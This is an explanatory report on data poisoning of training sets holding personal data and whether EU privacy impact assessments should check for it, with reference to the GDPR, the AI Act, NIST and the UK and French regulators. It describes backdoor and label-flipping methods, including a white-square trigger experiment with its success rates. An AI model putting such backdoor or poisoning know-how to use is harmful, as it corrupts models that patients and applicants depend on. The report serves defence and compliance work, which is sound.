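# Data poisoning of training sets that contain personal data: how it is done, how it is detected, and whether a privacy assessment should check for it

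## What data poisoning is and what a privacy assessment does

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training records so that a model trained on them behaves as an attacker wants. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), dates the first known attack, on software that generated signatures for computer worms, to 2006. Researchers have since poisoned spam filters, face recognition systems, language models and models that use tables of health and financial data. Many such models learn from records about people. In the European Union, an organisation that plans a risky use of such records must first carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which examines how that use could affect those people. Whether a DPIA should check for poisoning is disputed.

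The most common kind of model learns from examples with known answers. A hospital that wants software to spot pneumonia on chest X-rays, for example, collects several thousand old images, each with a label, the answer a radiologist recorded. The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The training software runs an image through the formula, compares the result with the label, and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this across the whole set until the total error, called the loss, stops falling. The hospital then tests the model on images it held back and, if the results are good, uses it on new patients. A language model learns in much the same way from text, with the next word as the answer. The training software fits the parameters to whatever records it receives, without checking whether the labels are true.

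### Poisoning, honest error and drift

NIST defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data and inserts or modifies samples in it. The definition therefore covers only deliberate changes made before or during training.

A tired radiologist who records the wrong diagnosis also puts a false label into the training set. The file may look exactly like one that a saboteur changed, and it has the same effect on the model's parameters. NIST nevertheless excludes inaccuracy without an adversary from its subject. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, likewise class a language model's invented facts as mainly a reliability problem, since no active attacker is involved. The practical difference is that an attacker can choose the records that do the most damage, or the damage that is hardest to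 see, whereas honest mistakes result from causes such as fatigue or a badly designed form.

Data drift is a change in the world that leaves old records correct but out of date. For example, if a lender trained its model in a boom, income may predict default differently in a recession, even though nobody has altered the lender's records. The usual remedy is to retrain on recent data, but this can let in poisoned data. NIST gives the example of systems that detect cyberattacks on industrial plants. Operators often retrain these systems to keep up with drift, so an attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining and cause the system to miss a real attack later.

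Data poisoning differs from attacks on a finished model in its timing. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input, not the model. According to NIST, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its verification steps in the second half of 2020, some using masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. None of those tricks requires access to training data. Membership inference also targets a finished model, using its outputs to work out whether a given person's record was in the training set. Model poisoning happens during training, but the attacker tampers with the model's parameters rather than the records. It is most common in federated learning, where participants such as hospitals keep their data and send only model updates to a central server. Any participant can carry out the attack by sending a corrupt update.

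### What the attacker wants, knows and controls

NIST calls an attack that makes a model worse at everything an availability attack, because a model that fails often enough is useless. A rival could attempt one by scrambling the repayment outcomes in a lender's files. Targeted poisoning causes errors only on chosen cases, so that the lender's model approves one applicant it should refuse, or a hospital's model underrates the danger for patients from one district. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. For example, a hospital's model might read every scan correctly except those with a particular mark in the margin, which it always reports as healthy. A backdoor attacker must alter the training records and, later, an input, and NIST knows of no other attack in the literature that needs control over both.

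Degradation and backdoors differ considerably in how visible they are. Khan and Abusaqer (2026) compared the two in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, using two standard sets of small greyscale images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. Each set had 8,000 images for training and 2,000 for testing. To degrade the models, they gave 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the training images a random wrong label. At 20 per cent, the accuracy of logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, fell from 90 to 83 per cent on the digits, a loss that ordinary testing would reveal. A random forest, which combines the results of 100 decision trees, lost less than one percentage point.

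For the backdoor, they stamped a small white square in the corner of some training images and relabelled all of those images as one class. With 5 per cent of the training data poisoned, the random forest did as well on clean digits as before (94.80 per cent against 94.75), but it assigned every test image with the square to the attacker's class. The success rate was at least 96.67 per cent in every backdoor run. These percentages do not transfer to patient files, because the images were small, the models were older types, and one record in twenty is a lot to slip into a hospital archive unnoticed. But for patient files too, a good score on clean test records cannot rule out a backdoor.

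Attackers also differ in how much they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's design. Few real attackers know this much, and researchers assume it mainly to test defences against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about the system but may be able to query the model and read its answers. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, for instance someone who has similar data and knows which features the model uses. NIST singles out finance and healthcare as fields where knowing the features matters, because organisations there often extract features from the raw records before training a model.

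Attackers differ in what they can change as well as in what they know. A records clerk with write access can change both the content of a file and its label. A patient who uploads a photograph controls the image but not its label, which a doctor assigns. A software supplier may be able to alter the training code without ever seeing a record.

The terms below recur throughout the literature.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
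|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | Changing the recorded answer and leaving the rest of the record alone | A clerk changes "defaulted" to "repaid" on old loan files. |
| Clean-label poisoning | Poisoning in which every record still carries a label that looks correct to a reviewer | A patient submits a subtly altered photograph of a mole, and the dermatologist labels the mole correctly. |
| Poisoning rate | The poisoned share of the training records | Fifty forged files among a lender's 10,000 make a rate of 0.5 per cent. |
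| Poison count | The absolute number of poisoned records | The same lender has a count of 50, and would still have 50 if its archive held a million files. |
| Attack success rate | The share of targeted or triggered inputs on which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted | A lender's tester adds the trigger to 200 applications that deserve refusal, and the model approves 190: 95 per cent. |

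Label flipping and clean-label poisoning are methods that can each serve more than one aim. Flipping labels at random reduces the model's overall performance, while flipping a few labels on records that resemble one target can be enough to make the model misclassify that target. NIST considers clean-label poisoning more realistic when someone other than the attacker labels the data, though clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned records to work.

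### When training records are personal data

European data protection law covers a training set only if the set contains personal data. The main statute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Its Article 4, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A natural person is a living human being, not a company, and the person the information relates to is called the data subject. A patient number, a trail of locations or a combination of physical and economic details can identify someone even without a name, so deleting the names from a hospital's X-rays does not by itself take them outside the law.

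Whether records are personal data also depends on who holds them. A briefing by another law firm, Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), describes a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice under which the same records may be personal data for one organisation but not for an independent recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. In October 2026 the member states' governments agreed to keep the definition of personal data and add a provision on this point. This is so far only a negotiating position. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that talks with the European Parliament begin once its members have settled their own position.

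Some poisoned records are hard to classify under the definition of personal data. Suppose a fraudster adds fifty loan histories for people who have never existed. These records describe no natural person, so on the plain wording they are not personal data, and nobody could ask to see them or have them corrected. But a record containing a real address or photograph may relate to a real person. The lender does not know which fifty files are false, so it has little choice but to handle all 10,000 as personal data.

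The harm, too, falls on people, namely the applicants whom the corrupted model wrongly refuses, and many of them will not be in the training set. Article 35, which governs DPIAs, is inconsistent about whose risks count. Its first paragraph refers to high risk to "natural persons", its list of what a DPIA must contain mentions only risks to "data subjects", and its clause on safeguards adds the rights of "other persons concerned".

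A lender that both trains and uses the model can largely avoid the difficulty, because each applicant becomes a data subject when the model processes her application. CNIL's *Carrying out an data protection impact assessment if necessary* (2024), guidance from the French data protection authority, recommends one general DPIA for development and deployment when the same organisation is responsible for both and already knows the intended use. A company that trains a model without knowing how its customers will use it can assess only the development phase, which makes it much harder to consider the people whom a poisoned model would later harm.

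### How a DPIA proceeds

The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data and is legally responsible for it, must carry out a DPIA before it starts any processing that is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Article 35 lists some types of processing that require one. These cover, for example, a hospital that trains a model on health data on a large scale, and a lender whose automated profiling leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. National authorities publish lists of further cases.

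For other processing, European guidelines offer nine criteria, including sensitive data, vulnerable people, the combination of datasets and innovative technology. CNIL presumes that processing that meets two of them needs a DPIA, though a controller can rebut this by establishing that people face no high risk. It also calls for a DPIA when processing meets fewer than two criteria but the risks are significant. When a developer trains a general-purpose model on personal data, CNIL expects a DPIA in most cases, because nobody can list all the uses of such a model in advance.

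The controller must ask its data protection officer for advice, if it has one, and where appropriate it seeks the views of the data subjects or their representatives. For the hospital with the X-ray model, the work would then run roughly as follows, in the order of EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026), a draft form from the board of Europe's data protection authorities:

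1. The hospital describes the processing: which images and reports it will use, for what purpose, on which systems, and what happens to them from collection to deletion.
2. It asks whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. If 20,000 images would train the model as well as 80,000, it will struggle to justify the other 60,000.
3. It identifies the risks to people and scores each for likelihood and severity, often on scales of two to five levels. A very severe impact can make a risk unacceptable even when the event is unlikely.
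4. It chooses measures against those risks, such as tighter access to the images or stricter terms for a supplier.
5. It scores the risks again with the measures in place. What remains is the residual risk, and on that basis the hospital approves the project, approves it on conditions or abandons it. If the residual risk is still high and the hospital wants to go ahead, it must consult the supervisory authority. An authority that thinks the plan would break the law has up to eight weeks, with a possible extension of six, to give written advice.
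6. It reviews the assessment where necessary, and at least when the risk changes. A decision to take images from an outside clinic would be a likely occasion.

A security risk assessment often covers the same databases and intruders as a DPIA, but it starts from the threat to an organisation's systems and the severity of the outcome, whereas a DPIA starts from harm to people. A technical test produces a measurement, such as the success rate Khan and Abusaqer obtained when they stamped their white square on test images. A DPIA or security assessment contains such a measurement only if somebody has run the test.

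When the hospital's privacy team reaches the third step, it has to decide what to do about poisoning, which CNIL includes among the AI risks to take into account. The team could check for poisoning as part of the DPIA, by examining the records or the trained model or having someone else do so. It could record that the security or data staff have checked, and rely on their result. Or it could leave poisoning out, on the view that sabotage of a training set is entirely a security matter.

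## The case for checking in the privacy assessment

The GDPR does not mention data poisoning, so the case for checking for it in a DPIA rests on broader duties. A controller must keep personal data accurate, protect them against tampering, and assess in advance any processing likely to put people at high risk. Someone who poisons a training set tampers with the data and often makes them inaccurate, and the resulting model can harm people. On this view, the hospital's privacy team must take some responsibility for protecting its X-ray collection from sabotage. The French and British data protection authorities both name poisoning in their advice to controllers, though neither tells the privacy team to run a test itself.

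### Accuracy, integrity and Article 35

The accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires the controller to take every reasonable step to correct or delete personal data that are wrong for the purpose it uses them for. Suppose an intruder changes the label from "pneumonia" to "healthy" on 300 of the hospital's X-rays. Each of those records now contains false information about a real patient. The patients' treatment may not suffer, because the training set is a copy of the clinical archive, but the principle applies to the copy too. The hospital uses the copy to train a model to recognise pneumonia, and the false labels are wrong for that purpose.

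Article 5(1)(f) of the GDPR, the principle of integrity and confidentiality, requires appropriate security, including protection against unauthorised processing. The GDPR counts alteration as processing, so the intruder has also processed the patients' data without authority. Mondaq's legal commentary *Data Breach Notification* reports that the EDPB, which also produced the draft DPIA form, treats altered data as a breach of integrity in its draft form for reporting data breaches.

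Article 35 requires the hospital to act on these principles in advance. Rijo (2026) explains in *DPIA* that the assessment must cover the risks to individuals and the safeguards and security measures planned against them. If false labels could lead the model to miss pneumonia, the planned processing carries a risk to patients' health. A DPIA that left out a realistic threat of this kind would be incomplete.

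The principles in Article 5 cover some kinds of poisoning better than others. A patient who uploads a subtly altered photograph of her own mole has not broken into anything, so her photograph is hard to describe as an unauthorised change to the hospital's records. The accuracy principle fits a little better because the photograph no longer shows the mole as it is, but the dermatologist's label is still correct. The fifty invented borrowers in the lender's files are even harder to cover, because if their records are not personal data, neither principle applies to them.

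Article 35 avoids most of this difficulty because it concerns the risk that the lender's processing creates for people. Whether the lender's model wrongly refuses someone therefore matters much more than whether each forged file counts as personal data. This makes the argument from Article 35 stronger than the argument that poisoning is tampering with personal data. However, it applies only where the processing poses a high risk, because the law does not otherwise require a DPIA.

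### What the French and British regulators advise

CNIL gives the clearest official support for checking. Its guidance on DPIAs for AI development lists risks that controllers should take into account, among them "known attacks specific to AI systems". Its three examples are data poisoning, backdoor insertion, and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a finished model. The same list includes discrimination by a system that performs worse for some groups of people. An attacker who made the hospital's model underestimate the danger for patients from one district would cause such discrimination, so a team that considered only discrimination would still have reason to ask whether poisoning could cause it.

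CNIL also wants controllers to look at each source of data separately and then at the combined set. If the hospital adds images from two outside clinics to its own, it has three sources to examine. A weakness at one clinic could affect the model that all the patients depend on.

The analysis extends to a model that the hospital buys and then adapts. The hospital may never see the original training records, and CNIL suggests that it work from information the supplier provides. For this reason, CNIL encourages developers of foundation models (large models that others adapt for their own uses) to share or publish their DPIAs. But it accepts that a published DPIA may leave out confidential security information. A hospital worried about a backdoor would want that information, so it may have to ask for it in the contract.

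Most of the measures CNIL proposes have other purposes, such as keeping data confidential, reducing the use of personal data or helping people exercise their rights. A few could also help against poisoning. The hospital could limit access to the training data, because someone with access might be able to modify the system, and it could record people's actions so that staff can later explain abnormal behaviour. CNIL also mentions audits with simulated attacks, mainly to find errors or biases against particular groups. It recommends no method for finding poisoned records, and it covers security in a separate sheet. This is guidance, so a controller may meet its duties in another way. But CNIL enforces the GDPR in France, and a French hospital would need a good reason for leaving out a risk on CNIL's list.

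The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) offers weaker support. *Five steps to protect your organisation from AI-powered cyber threats*, an ICO blog post from May 2026, lists data poisoning among seven threats, alongside AI-written phishing messages and deepfakes. The ICO warns that attackers may corrupt training data or manipulate a model's outputs to cause harm or extract sensitive data. It advises organisations whose AI tools process high-risk personal data to have a DPIA "and appropriate safeguards in place, including against AI-targeting attacks". This wording treats the safeguards as separate from the DPIA, so an organisation could follow the advice in full by having its security staff deal with poisoning and its privacy staff write the DPIA.

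### Where poisoning fits in the European template

Neither the draft assessment form, EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026), nor the accompanying notes, EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026), contain the words "poisoning" or "backdoor". Several parts of the form could still cover poisoning. The hospital might use them as follows; the entries on the right are illustrations.

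| Part of the template | What the EDPB wants to know | A possible entry on poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 Scope | What the assessment leaves out, and why | The reason, if the team leaves poisoning to the security staff |
| 1.3 Supporting assets | The systems, people and suppliers whose compromise could affect individuals | The image archive, the labelling software, the training code and any bought-in model |
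| 2.2.b Data quality | Metrics, requirements or thresholds for each kind of data | The share of labels that must agree with a second radiologist's reading |
| 2.3.a Principles of Article 5 | Measures for accuracy, integrity and the other principles | A procedure for correcting false labels |
| 2.3.e Security | Security measures and how well they work | Limits on who can edit labels, and a log of every edit |
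| 4.1.a Abnormal events | Threats, how they could arise, who or what could cause them, and the effect on people | A supplier's employee relabels images, and the model misses pneumonia |
| 4.2.c Plan | The responsible team, the timetable and the arrangements for monitoring | Who examines the records and the model, and by when |

Section 4.1.a is the most natural place to check for poisoning. The EDPB tells controllers to identify in that section "at least" threats that could lead to illegitimate access, disappearance or "undesired modification" of data. According to the EDPB's notes, the section covers harm that arises when something doesn't go as planned or a malicious person intervenes, while section 3.1 covers harm that the processing can cause even when it works as designed. The notes list wrong access rights, insider abuse, outside attacks and use of the wrong dataset as typical causes.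 A hospital that left out modification of its labels would leave an obvious gap. The word "modification" describes label flipping better than it describes adding forged records, but the section also covers threats to data integrity in general, which include both.

Data quality checks are a less reliable way to deal with poisoning. Suppose the hospital requires at least 98 per cent of its labels to be correct, so a set of 80,000 images could have 1,600 false labels and still pass. If the errors come from tired radiologists, they will probably be spread across many kinds of patient and do limited damage. An attacker could put all 1,600 on images from one group, or use them to teach the model a trigger, and the set would still pass. Clean-label poisoning would not count against the threshold, because its labels are correct.

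The security section has a different gap. The EDPB suggests considering measures such as encryption and the ability to restore data after an incident. Encryption helps keep outsiders from reading or altering stored images, but it doesn't stop a clerk who has permission to edit them or a clinic that delivers bad images. A backup helps only if the hospital made it before the poisoning.

Once the team has described the threat, it must score it. According to the EDPB's notes, dependent or vulnerable data subjects, such as patients, and high exposure to outside adversaries can both raise the score. The hospital may have little idea how likely sabotage is, but it can say more about severity, because a missed pneumonia can be fatal.

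All this depends on a draft template, which the EDPB adopted on 10 March 2026, published on 14 April and opened to comments until 9 June. Organisations do not have to use it, and those that do may keep their own method of analysing risk, according to the EDPB's press release *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026). After the consultation, the national authorities are to adopt the template either as their only form or as a "meta-template" that their own forms must match. The template may still change before then, according to the EDPB's consultation page (2026). Searches up to early December 2026 found no final version.

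The template may eventually become compulsory. Under a pending EU proposal, the European Commission would review a DPIA template and methodology prepared by the EDPB, then adopt them in a binding implementing act. *EDPB adopts common DPIA template*, a briefing by the law firm Matheson, notes that it was still uncertain in spring 2026 whether the final law would include this provision. If it does, and section 4.1.a stays as it is, every controller that must carry out a DPIA will have to write something about undesired modification.

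### A compulsory review with a name on it

Timing is also a practical reason to check for poisoning in the DPIA. Before the GDPR took effect in May 2018, EU law required controllers to notify regulators of most processing, and regulators checked risky processing in advance. The GDPR replaced this system with self-assessment, so for many organisations the DPIA is now the only review that the law requires before they start collecting data. A hospital may also need approval from an ethics committee, and the EU AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems. But CNIL notes that the AI Act's documentation duties fall mainly on the provider of a system, and that some processing needs a DPIA even though the system is not high-risk under that Act.

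A review at this stage is useful because many precautions against poisoning are easiest to take before the data is collected. The hospital can still choose which clinics to accept images from, require each to document where its images came from, and keep an untouched copy of every delivery. If it merges 80,000 images without recording their sources and finds a suspicious group of labels a year later, it may not be able to tell which clinic sent them.

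Supporters of the DPIA also value it because it makes someone accountable. The template includes the controller's name and lists its suppliers and their duties. The EDPB wants a responsible official, such as the managing director, to formally approve the assessment. The data protection officer advises on it and, as Rijo adds, has a legal duty to monitor how the organisation carries out its DPIAs. If a clinic supplies poisoned images, the hospital cannot simply blame the clinic, because the hospital decided to use them.

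An organisation that fails to carry out a required DPIA can be fined up to 10 million euros or 2 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of core principles such as accuracy and integrity, the limit is 20 million euros or 4 per cent. A successful attack is not in itself a breach, because no controller can exclude every saboteur and the law requires only appropriate security and reasonable steps. The hospital's liability would therefore depend heavily on what it did before the attack.

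Draft guidelines that the EDPB published in September 2026 would make the written record more important. According to Mondaq's *To Fine Or Not To Fine* (2026), the EDPB proposes that authorities should normally fine an organisation that intentionally or negligently commits an infringement that is not minor. An organisation could be negligent if it was in a position to know that it was breaking the law, even if it did not know. The EDPB would also give significant weight to decisions documented before the infringement. The guidelines cover fines in general, but they fairly clearly bear on poisoning. Now that CNIL and the ICO have published warnings, a controller will find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected such an attack, and a DPIA that seriously analyses the risk would be good evidence of care.

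### When a listed risk becomes a check

None of this guarantees that anyone looks at the data. A privacy officer can enter "data poisoning: low" in section 4.1.c, where the controller scores each risk, without opening any of the X-rays. The score also affects whether anyone outside the organisation sees the assessment, because a controller must consult the authority in advance only if it finds that a high risk remains. An authority can still object later, but a fine does not help a patient whom the model has already misdiagnosed. Rijo records that FC Barcelona received a fine under Article 35 even though it had rated 14 of 17 risks as low.

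The EDPB's notes require the controller to state whether it has planned, partly implemented or fully implemented each measure that supports the principles of Article 5. "Implemented" means that the measure operates in practice, "not just on paper", and that evidence shows it works as intended. If the hospital proposes to compare the labels in its training set with the signed radiology reports, it should record that measure as "planned" until somebody has made the comparison.

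The form also allows conditional approval, which lets processing go ahead only after the controller has met stated conditions. This matters because the first version of a DPIA is written before the data is collected, when there are no records to examine and no model to test. The hospital could approve collecting the images but make training conditional on the label comparison, and use on patients conditional on a backdoor test of the finished model. The privacy team would not have to carry out either test, but it would need to see the results before the next stage began and have them explained by someone who understands what they can and cannot rule out.

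The EDPB does not require the hospital to do any of this specifically for poisoning. It accepts "planned" as a status and lets the controller judge what evidence is good enough. The controller can easily misjudge this. A log of edits may work perfectly and still miss every label an attacker changed before the hospital switched the log on. The EDPB also wants evidence that the processing works as intended, and the hospital might offer its model's high accuracy on clean test images. But a model with a backdoor can also have high accuracy on clean images, as Khan and Abusaqer showed with their white square.

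A check can also go out of date. In Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Publishes Five-Step Plan to Counter Emerging AI-Powered Attacks*, an ICO spokesperson warned organisations not to rely on "a point-in-time assessment". The warning concerned the security of suppliers, but it applies equally to a model that the hospital retrains every three months on new images. Article 35 requires a review at least when the risk changes, and the hospital might decide that another delivery from a familiar clinic doesn't change it. To avoid revisiting that question every quarter, the hospital could require in the plan that each new batch go through the same comparison before training, and name the team responsible for stopping the batch if it fails.

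## The case for checking in security testing and data management

A technical team will probably be the one that can stop a bad batch of X-rays, so opponents of using the DPIA would leave checking for poisoning to the people who manage the hospital's data and test its systems. Those people can open the records, halt a training run and repeat a test a month later. The privacy assessment would at most refer to their work. Several laws and standards already assign the task to security staff or to the companies that build AI systems, and the EU AI Act does so most explicitly.

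### Objections to using a DPIA

The law requires a DPIA before processing starts, when the hospital may not yet hold any images. Poison can arrive later in any delivery of images, through a clerk's edits, or in an update to a purchased model. Suppose the hospital's software retrains the model every Sunday night on that week's images, and on Friday a clinic sends 200 images with false labels. A check helps only if it runs before the retraining, so engineers have to build it into the software that loads the images. Even if the privacy team makes that check a condition of approval, the team still relies on the engineers' test.

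The people who write a DPIA may also lack the skills to check for poisoning. Opponents argue that they are mostly lawyers and privacy officers, few of whom could test a model for a backdoor. Almada's *Law & Compliance in AI Security & Data Protection*, which sets out about 15 hours of self-study on AI for privacy professionals, gives this some indirect support. Almada assumes that they know the GDPR but not the technology, and aims only to give them the vocabulary to talk to software developers. IT staff have a separate course. A privacy officer with this training could ask a data scientist sensible questions about poisoning, but might struggle to tell a thorough test from a poor one. A managing director who then signs the DPIA could trust the model more than the test justified. The objection is much weaker if the hospital has a data scientist help write the DPIA.

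Checking for poisoning only in DPIAs would also miss the many training sets that contain no personal data. The same hospital might use a model that predicts faults in its ventilators from sensor readings. A saboteur could poison those readings, and a DPIA would not cover them.

Privacy measures can even remove the reason for a DPIA. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. Its *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025) includes synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the statistics of real ones, among its protections for training sets. If the hospital generated artificial X-rays from poisoned originals, the copies might carry the same false pattern. The hospital would still have to consider a DPIA for the generating step, because that step uses real patients' images, but a company that bought the artificial set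 might have no personal data to assess. This is a good reason to check every training set for poisoning, though it doesn't justify leaving poisoning out of a DPIA that the hospital has to write anyway.

Finally, the harm often falls on people outside the training set. If the hospital sells its model to clinics abroad, a missed pneumonia harms a patient there, while the people whose X-rays trained the model may notice nothing. Much of a DPIA concerns how many images the hospital needs, how long it keeps them and how patients can exercise their rights, none of which helps the patient abroad. Safety testing of a medical device starts with the patients who will depend on it. Article 35 can cover the patient abroad, because it refers to risks to "natural persons", but the hospital's privacy team will know little about her or how the clinic uses the model.

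### The duty in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act treats poisoning as a cybersecurity issue. Article 15(5), as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the technical solutions must include measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attempts to manipulate the training data set. The same duty covers tampering with pre-trained components, such as a foundation model that the hospital buys and adapts.

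This list is demanding, and more specific than anything in the GDPR. Restricting access to the image archive helps to prevent poisoning. The developer also needs a way to notice an attack and repair the model afterwards. However, Article 15(5) prescribes no test and sets no tolerable error rate, and the words "where appropriate" leave room for argument. It is also unclear whether "unauthorised third parties" covers a clerk who has permission to edit labels, or a patient who uploads an altered photograph of her own mole.

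The duty falls on the provider, broadly the organisation that develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. According to a recital to the Act, as published by the Future of Life Institute, providers should take suitable security measures, and training data sets are one example of what attackers can exploit. Opponents of checking for poisoning in the DPIA can fairly point out that this puts the duty on the organisation that has the training records. A lender that buys a credit-scoring model will write a DPIA about using it, but may never see the loan files used to train it.

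Article 10, on data governance, requires suitable practices for collecting data, recording their origin, and labelling and cleaning them, according to the version on the European Commission's *Article 10* page. It does not mention poisoning, but it requires data sets to be, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". A false label is an error whether an attacker planted it or a radiologist made a mistake, so the hospital can correct it without proving a motive. The rule also covers validation and test sets, which is useful because an attacker who put the same false labels in the test set could make a damaged model appear accurate. Article 10 helps less against clean-label poisoning, where the labels are correct, and for that the provider would have to rely on Article 15(5).

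Engineers already study honest errors and attacks together. According to *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), robustness research deals with unwanted changes in a model's outputs, which can come from adversarial or non-adversarial factors affecting the training data. This combined approach suits a hospital, where data staff would first see that 300 labels disagree with the signed radiology reports and would learn only later, if ever, whether somebody had changed them on purpose.

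Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to apply. Lawmakers explained that technical standards and national arrangements for assessing systems were late, which had made compliance harder than expected. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a law firm's briefing, gives the new dates:

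| Type of high-risk system | Example | Articles 10 and 15 apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act | The lender's credit-scoring model | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the safety laws listed in Annex I | The hospital's X-ray model, if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus also affects how engineers may search for poisoned data. To check whether false labels are concentrated among patients of one ethnic origin, they would need to know each patient's ethnic origin, which the GDPR treats as sensitive. The Omnibus extends an existing permission to use such data, exceptionally and with strict safeguards, to more of the organisations that build and use AI. But the permission is for detecting and correcting bias, so engineers who wanted to use it to look for poisoning would need advice from privacy staff, who would not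 be involved under the opposing view.

### NIST, the British code and the ETSI standard

NIST's taxonomy of attacks, in the 2025 edition of AI 100-2, groups them by the attacker's goal. For models that classify or predict, it treats poisoning as an attack on availability, or on integrity if the poisoning is targeted or plants a backdoor. Privacy attacks, including membership inference and the reconstruction of training records, are a separate group. In this taxonomy, someone who relabels the hospital's X-rays violates the model's integrity but not the patients' privacy.

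NIST's taxonomy supports the opposing view less than it might seem to, because NIST uses "privacy" to mean keeping information secret, whereas European data protection law also requires personal data to be accurate and protected from tampering. The taxonomy also creates no legal duties. It does suggest that detecting poisoned data takes different skills from preventing leaks.

The UK government's AI Cyber Security Code of Practice, published in January 2025, tells developers and the organisations that operate AI systems to consider poisoning in threat modelling (a structured study of how someone might attack a system) and to keep that study up to date. It also gives responsibilities to "data custodians", who control permissions and the integrity of the data, a role that the manager of the image archive could fill at the hospital. The Code says that developers will probably discover poisoned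 public data only after training, if at all, so it asks them to record where they obtained the data. This fits the first objection to the DPIA, since a record of sources is still useful long after the initial approval.

Sotiropoulos's official guide to the Code, *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, makes a distinction similar to NIST's. It groups poisoning with backdoors, evasion and supply-chain attacks, and lists privacy attacks separately. Sotiropoulos notes that privacy and data protection law covers "a very small part of the Code", but he tells organisations to consult the ICO's guidance because following the Code does not excuse them from other legal duties.

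The Code is voluntary. ETSI, a European standards body, based a technical specification, TS 104 223, on it in April 2025 and later a European standard, EN 304 223. These are voluntary too, but the hospital's contract with a supplier could require the supplier to follow them. The hospital would then have to decide what counts as proof of compliance. Sotiropoulos gives examples of how to meet the Code but leaves how to verify compliance to standards bodies and certifiers.

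### What the privacy authorities leave out

The EDPS guidance mentions poisoning, but not in its headings. Section 5.4, on security, covers three risks, and Annex 3 is a checklist of the risks in the guidance, arranged by stage of development.

| Part of the guidance | Mention of poisoning | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| 5.4, introduction | An example of an AI-specific threat, with a definition in a footnote | None at this point |
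| 5.4.1, disclosure of training data in outputs | None | Less data, added noise, synthetic data, blocks on verbatim copying |
| 5.4.2, data storage and breaches | An example of damage to data integrity | Pseudonymisation, encryption, synthetic data, secure coding, multi-factor login |
| 5.4.3, leakage through programming interfaces | None | Access limits, logging, security audits, patches |
| Annex 3, checklist | None | None; the annex lists only principles and risks |

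None of the measures in section 5.4.2 involves checking the records for false ones. The EDPS deals with data quality under accuracy, where it recommends high-quality training data and tests with unusual cases and adversarial examples. It also tells institutions that buy a system to ask how the supplier protected the model's integrity during development.

The EDPS also explains in section 5.4.2 that if someone damages the integrity of the data, the system might malfunction or give incorrect results, whereas a loss of confidentiality affects individuals. This comes close to the opposing view that poisoning is a problem for systems and leaks are a problem for people. That distinction doesn't suit a hospital, where an incorrect result can leave a patient untreated. But the EDPS accepts that compromised training data can lead to a personal data breach and warns that its list of risks is not exhaustive,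 so it doesn't exclude poisoning from data protection.

The AI audit toolkit from the ICO, the British data protection regulator, supports checking for poisoning in the privacy assessment. Its section *Information security and integrity* lists data poisoning, model inversion, data leakage and model theft among the AI-specific security risks that an organisation should assess. It tells organisations to include a thorough assessment of security risks in the DPIA. This is firmer than the ICO's blog post of May 2026, which an organisation could follow while keeping security testing separate from the DPIA.

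The toolkit also addresses the objection about skills. The ICO expects organisations to consult software engineers, data scientists and statisticians, among others, so the privacy officer does not have to assess the risk alone. It expects organisations to test the accuracy and integrity of personal information they obtain indirectly from third parties. For the hospital, that would mean testing the images outside clinics send, which is closer to a check for poisoning than anything in section 5.4 of the EDPS guidance. But the ICO proposes mainly encryption and limits on access to prevent inappropriate changes to datasets, and these do little against insiders.

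The ICO's general guidance on AI and data protection further supports the opposing view. As of April 2024, its security chapter covered model inversion and membership inference but not poisoning. The ICO also said that adversarial examples, the altered inputs used in evasion attacks, might not raise data protection concerns, because the security principle protects personal data and such an attack may compromise only the system. Opponents could say the same of the fifty invented borrowers in the lender's files. But the ICO added that such attacks can sometimes threaten people's rights, as when a face recognition system mistakes one person for another. A lender's model that refuses the wrong applicants could also threaten their rights.

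### California's separate reviews

California's privacy agency has separate rules for privacy risk assessments and cybersecurity audits, both in regulations that took effect in January 2026. In a risk assessment, a business weighs the benefits of a particular use of personal information against the risks to consumers' privacy. It must do this, for example, before using people's information to train an automated system for significant decisions such as hiring. A cybersecurity audit examines the security programme that protects personal information across the business. Larger businesses and those that trade heavily in personal information must have one every year. The auditor may be an employee but must be independent, and cannot rely mainly on managers' assurances.

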